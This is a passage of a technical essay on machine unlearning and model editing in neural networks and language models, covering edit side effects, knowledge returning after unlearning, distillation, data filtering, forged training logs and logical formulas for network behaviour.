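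These are worst cases. They do not apply to a developer who kept the training data, or to a system that has memorised it, because the answer can then be worked out from the system's weights. For learners like the one with exam marks, Radić and colleagues prove that handling any request to forget up to m examples requires storing on the order of m times as much information as ordinary learning. A company that wants to honour deletion requests without keeping the data would need a system that stores more information about the people in that data.

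## Why language models that behave alike respond differently to the same change

The side effects of editing or unlearning depend on the method, the request and the starting weights, even among sets of weights that give the same answers. Postulate U4 (syntax irrelevance) rules out the corresponding dependence for logical update operators. Applied here, it would require that two networks with the same output for every input still match on every input after the same method carries out the same request. Methods that look for the smallest change to the weights fail this requirement even in a tiny network.

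### Two networks that add

Two networks each take a pair of non-negative numbers, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, and return their sum. Each computes two hidden numbers, called features, then multiplies them by its output weights and adds the results. The "separate" network has the features x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> and the output weights 1 and 1. The "summing" network has the features x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> and the output weights 1 and 0. Many real networks also replace negative features with zero, which would change nothing here because no feature is negative.

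The developer wants to raise the answer for the input (1, 0) from 1 to 2 with the smallest possible change to the output weights. Both networks have the features 1 and 0 for this input, so the smallest edit to each adds 1 to its first output weight.

| | Separate network | Summing network |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights before | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Output weights after | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Function after | 2x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> | 2x<sub>1</sub> + 2x<sub>2</sub> |
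| Answer for (1, 0), previously 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer for (0, 1), previously 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both edits meet the request, but only the summing network has changed its answer for (0, 1). No test of the two networks' answers before the edit could have revealed this difference.

The networks agree again if the developer also requires the old answer for (0, 1). The separate network already meets this requirement. In the summing network, the features for (0, 1) are 1 and 1, so the edit has to add 1 to the first output weight and subtract 1 from the second. The new weights (2, −1) give 2(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − x<sub>2</sub>, which is 2x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>. Two requirements were enough because only two output weights could change. A language model has billions of weights, and the list of answers it should keep is too long to write.

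The same calculation works for larger layers. Let h be the features and r the wanted change in the output for the features h<sub>e</sub>. Another network can use the features Qh instead, where Q is any invertible matrix, and compensate in its output weights. The smallest edit to those weights then changes the output for h by

r × (h<sub>e</sub><sup>T</sup>Q<sup>T</sup>Qh) / (h<sub>e</sub><sup>T</sup>Q<sup>T</sup>Qh<sub>e</sub>)

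If Q only rotates or reflects the features, Q<sup>T</sup>Q is the identity matrix and the two networks still give the same outputs after the edit. Their outputs can differ if Q stretches or shears the features.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that the features of a network with two linear layers can take almost any form without affecting its outputs on the training data. In one of their networks, which links items to places in a hierarchy, the features form the shape of an elephant when plotted. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights restricts this freedom, but requiring good performance on new inputs or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Among the networks with the smallest possible weights, the features are fixed up to rotation and reflection, so the smallest edit to the output layer that makes a given change would have the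 same result in all of them.

That agreement would not protect the keep list. A network that adds two numbers with the smallest possible weights passes only a multiple of their sum to its output layer, so that layer receives the same input for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every such network would raise both answers to 2.

Real language models can be rescaled or rearranged in fewer ways than linear networks without changing their behavior, because they apply a nonlinear step to each hidden number separately. But if that step only replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying a feature by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 still leaves the behavior unchanged. Suppose someone does this to x<sub>1</sub> in the separate network, and a developer then wants the answer for (1, 1) to rise from 2 to 3. The smallest edit to the original network gives 1.5x<sub>1</sub> + 1.5x<sub>2</sub>, while the smallest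 edit to the rescaled one gives about 1.99x<sub>1</sub> + 1.01x<sub>2</sub>.

### Measuring the change on outputs

A developer can avoid this problem by minimizing the change in the answers instead of the change in the weights. The separate and summing networks can both produce any function of the form ax<sub>1</sub> + bx<sub>2</sub> if their output weights are changed, so a measure that depends only on answers ranks the same options in the same way for both. The request for (1, 0) fixes a at 2. The measure then determines b by comparing the new answers for (0, 1) and (1, 1) with the old ones, which were 1 and 2.

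| Sampled inputs | What the edit minimises | New function | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Sum of squared changes | 2x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Sum of squared changes | 2x<sub>1</sub> | 0 |
| (0, 1) twice, (1, 1) once | Sum of squared changes | 2x<sub>1</sub> + ⅔x<sub>2</sub> | ⅔ |
| (0, 1) twice, (1, 1) once | Sum of absolute changes | 2x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> | 1 |
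| (0, 1) twice, (1, 1) once | Largest change | 2x<sub>1</sub> + ½x<sub>2</sub> | ½ |

In every row, the two networks end with the same function. Measuring changes in outputs thus restores syntax irrelevance, but the result depends on which inputs the developer samples and how they add up the changes. The update postulates leave a similar choice open, since they require a ranking of worlds but don't specify which one.

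Some editing methods already come close to this. ROME minimises the change in one layer's outputs for sampled keys. Recoding the keys with an invertible matrix doesn't affect how ROME changes the layer's function, provided its statistics are recomputed from the same text. AlphaEdit is less stable under recoding because of its size penalty and its fixed threshold for free directions. Multiplying every key by 10 multiplies the measured use of each direction by 100, so fewer directions count as free. The threshold also makes AlphaEdit's protection approximate, which causes problems in practice. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how far the values for preserved keys drifted over 2,000 successive edits to a Llama model. The drift under AlphaEdit kept growing and was often larger than under methods without its projection, such as MEMIT.

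Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, applies output-based measurement to the hidden states of language models. For a small change δ to a hidden state, the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities is approximately

½ δ<sup>T</sup>Gδ

The matrix G describes how strongly each direction of the hidden state affects the output. In 99 tests on 11 language models, the measured divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted divergence, with a median ratio of 1.000. The best step achieves the wanted change with the least predicted divergence. When Picozzi averaged G over a set of reference prompts, the resulting changes also worked on new prompts, and they disturbed the outputs on the reference prompts less than changes chosen by ordinary distance did.

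Comparing language models by their outputs also shows similarities that are harder to see in their hidden states. Picozzi ranked pairs of texts by how differently a language model continues them, and compared the rankings of ten independently trained models. The average correlation was 0.88, against 0.62 for rankings based on hidden states in the middle layers.

Coordinates can still affect the result through the damping term, a small term added to the calculation to keep steps from becoming enormous in directions that hardly affect the output. The step changes substantially if the standard damping term is used in the new coordinates, but stays the same to within one part in a trillion if the original term is converted along with everything else.

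The choice of distance matters for rare answers. Suppose an edit raises the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new is about 0.001 nats, because the old probabilities give that answer almost no weight. The divergence in the other direction is about 0.006 nats. Either value might seem negligible in an average over many prompts.

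Measuring change by outputs also can't help when two networks differ in the behaviors that editing can produce. A network whose only feature is x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> behaves exactly like the other two before the edit, but no change to its output weight can raise the answer for (1, 0) without also raising the answer for (0, 1). *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) draws a similar distinction for training steps chosen by measuring change on outputs. These steps don't depend on the coordinates used for a given family of functions, but they can still depend on how the weights produce those functions.

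When several edits are equally good, the optimiser determines which one results. Suppose a developer trains the separate network to raise its answer for (2, 1) from 3 to 4 and samples no other input. Plain gradient descent changes the output weights in proportion to the features, by 0.4 and 0.2. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, changes both by about 0.33. The answer for (0, 1) rises to 1.2 with gradient descent and to about 1.33 with Adam.

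### When removed knowledge returns

Researchers often test unlearning by training the altered language model further and measuring how quickly the removed knowledge comes back. This also tests syntax irrelevance, since it trains several networks to acquire the same behaviour.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, came close to testing it directly. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone, which made it the retain-only model for a request to forget Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's probabilities on both languages, until the divergence was close to zero. They trained a randomly initialized model in the same way.

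All three networks now behaved almost identically, but with further training on Korean, the formerly bilingual network relearned the language much faster than the other two, which learned at similar speeds. The result was the same when the networks had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

The networks matched imperfectly and were compared only on text like the training text, so they may have differed on other inputs. But the same limitations applied to the network with the random start, and it behaved like the retain-only model. The best explanation is that the bilingual network's weights still contained much of what it needed for Korean.

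Other evidence suggests that such knowledge may remain in the earlier layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a language model's hidden states before and after unlearning. They barely changed in the first two-thirds of the layers, apart from a somewhat larger shift for Chinese, and then diverged sharply. Unlearning seems to have changed mainly how the model turns its hidden states into an answer. This comparison depends on the coordinates each model uses for its hidden states, but it is fair here because the unlearned model started from the original's weights.

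The distance the weights have moved is a poor guide to whether unlearned knowledge will return. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a random change can move the weights a long way and wreck the network without unlearning anything in particular. It proposes measuring whether the change falls mainly on weights that matter for the forget set or for the retain set.

Even the optimiser affects how well forgetting lasts. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) found that optimisers that use less precise gradient information can make unlearning harder to reverse. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changed only the rule for updating the weights, so that it treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every entry separately. After further training on a small part of the forget set, less of the removed text had returned under the new rule for every unlearning objective tested. With NPO, the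 model stayed close to the retain-only model throughout.

### Fresh weights and filtered data

The randomly initialized network had learned the retain-only behaviour without the hidden knowledge of Korean. Lee and colleagues used this result to design a remedy in which they first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new network from random weights to reproduce the altered network's outputs. The second step is distillation, which developers already use to make smaller and cheaper language models. The new networks relearned the removed abilities much more slowly than networks that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a network trained without the forget data.

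Distillation works less well when the original unlearning was poor. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the network with 62% accuracy on the problems it should still solve and 6.8% on those it should no longer solve. With a method that makes answers to forgotten questions as uncertain as possible, the figures were 80% and 1.3%. Distillation still helped after RMU, but less than after the other method.

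Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly before distillation. They call this method UNDO:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the network starts again from random weights. In tests, a higher α made the removed abilities harder to relearn but required more training to restore the others. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a network trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

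On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, UNDO slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off between the two on this model. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the damaged network too briefly, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

Developers can also remove unwanted text before training begins, which produces something close to a retain-only model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on data without documents related to biological threats. For one version, they removed every document that a keyword search flagged as suspicious, about 8 to 9% of the data. For another, they used a small classifier to return the harmless ones in the final phase of training. Filtering added less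 than 1% to the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered language models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training did. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished language model's hidden states on harmful text.

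Filtering only keeps material out of training, so the resulting retain-only language models could still answer questions when the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data. A team at Anthropic had earlier reported success with this approach, but here the documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false texts familiarised the language models with the subject and so helped them guess better.

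Three other comparisons also favour action during training over unlearning afterwards:

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) | RMU, strict filtering, and a method that confines unwanted knowledge to chosen weights during training | The knowledge returned after 50 training steps with RMU and 350 with each of the others |
| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) | RMU, removal of whole documents, and removal of single tokens | In its largest networks, RMU withstood 1.5 times less training than document removal and 13 times less than token removal |
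| *DETER* (2026) | RMU, filtering alone, and filtering with active suppression of the topic during training | Active suppression more than doubled the resistance of either alternative at every size tested |

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also found that RMU's disadvantage grew with network size, though the largest network it tested had only 1.8 billion weights. *DETER* shows that a network can be harder to teach a topic than one that has never seen it, so resistance to relearning does not mean that a network resembles a retain-only model. A developer who wants an exact retain-only model would count the extra resistance as an error.

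### The same weights from different data

Networks with different weights can behave identically, and training on different data can produce the same weights. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) use the second fact to argue that nobody can prove unlearning from the finished weights alone.

The argument relies on the fact that different batches of training examples can change a model's weights in the same way. Each training step works out how each example in a batch would change the weights, then applies the average. Suppose a model has a single weight, and each record pulls it towards the record's own value. A batch with the values 1 and 3 has the same effect as one with 0 and 4, since both average 2. If the person whose value is 3 asks for deletion, the company can truthfully say that the same weight could have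 come from data without her record.

A training log does not prove that a model was trained without a deleted record. The log lists the weights after each step and the batch that produced them, so an auditor can repeat any step and check it. Thudi and colleagues show that a company could keep the recorded weights and replace each batch containing the deleted record with another that has nearly the same effect, which they call forging. The auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and the discrepancy from a forged batch may fall within that tolerance.

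Large batches make forging easier. If σ² is the variance of the effects of single records, the probability that the average effect of b random records is more than ε from its expected value is at most

σ² / (bε²)

With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, this is 1%. Two batches that are both within ε of the expected value are within 2ε of each other, so an auditor with a tolerance of 2ε could not distinguish them. Using a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues replaced batches of 1,000 images and matched the recorded weights to within about one millionth. When they drew the replacements from a pool of only 1,000 images, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth.

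They conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of the procedure that produced the weights, and that auditors need evidence that a company ran it. They say this invalidates existing approximate methods, which aim for weights close to those of a retrained network. That claim is too strong if the purpose is to remove information. Identical weights reveal the same information, however they were produced. And a forger, unlike an honest retraining run, chooses the replacement batches to imitate the effect of the deleted record, so the choice can carry information about that record. The possibility of forging is therefore a serious problem for proving that a deletion took place, but it does not show that closeness to a retrained network is worthless.

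Forging may also be easier to detect than the original experiment suggested. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), forged batches in later tests typically left larger errors than ordinary training randomness does. Whether an auditor can detect them depends on how strict a tolerance the auditor sets.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit, and proposes a statistical test of the outputs instead. The outputs should be nearly independent of the removed information and still useful for other purposes. An auditor can check this without a retrained network, but such a test would have given almost the same result for all three networks in the experiment with Korean, even though one of them could relearn the language much faster.

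### Networks whose behaviour fits in a formula

A logical formula can describe the whole behaviour of some small networks. Aravanis writes such formulas for binary networks, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and use a threshold to make their output 0 or 1. Each combination of inputs is a possible world, and the formula is true in exactly the worlds where the network outputs 1.

One of these networks learned to answer 1 when at least two of its three inputs were 1. Its behaviour passed through four stages in training:

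| Stage | The network answers 1 when | Correct answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | 4 |
| 2 | At least one input is 1 | 5 |
| 3 | The first or second input is 1 | 6 |
| 4 | At least two inputs are 1 | 8 |

Aravanis proves that a revision followed by a contraction can reproduce every such step. For the last step, the stage 3 formula is revised by "at least two inputs are 1" and then contracted by a tautology, which changes nothing. But the sentence used for the revision is the network's next formula. The proof always builds its sentences from the result, so it can describe a training step afterwards but cannot predict it. The simplest version of the theorem, which discards all old beliefs when there is a conflict, would hold even if someone replaced the network's answers at random between steps.

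A stronger version of the theorem uses operations that also obey Darwiche and Pearl's rules for repeated belief change. It assumes that no answer changes more than once during training. Aravanis found that this held in the three-input network and in one that learned to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 from 30 small images, but notes that nothing guarantees it. If a network learns an answer, loses it and learns it again, this version doesn't apply.

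The number of possible inputs is another limit. The network for digits reads 100 black or white pixels, so it has 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and the 30 training images give very little information about its complete formula. A formula for a language model would also have to replace each probability with a yes or no.

Once a developer has a formula, edit operators for classifiers can change it while satisfying syntax irrelevance. The developer would then have to put the edited formula back into a network, for example by training on the formula's answers. The distillation experiments suggest that the result would depend on whether that training began from the old weights or from new ones.

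The threshold also hides information that affects the next change. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and two networks produce 0.51 and 0.99 for the same input. Both answer 1, so their formulas can be identical. A training step that lowers each output by 0.02 changes only the first network's answer.

The same problem arises in the logic of repeated belief change. Two people can hold the same beliefs but differ in which they would give up first, so the same news can lead them to different conclusions. Darwiche and Pearl therefore apply their rules to an "epistemic state", which includes a ranking of possible worlds as well as the current beliefs. A network's weights are similar, since they determine both its current answers and how those answers will change. But the theorem shows only that some ranking could have produced the same sequence of answers, not that the weights contain one.
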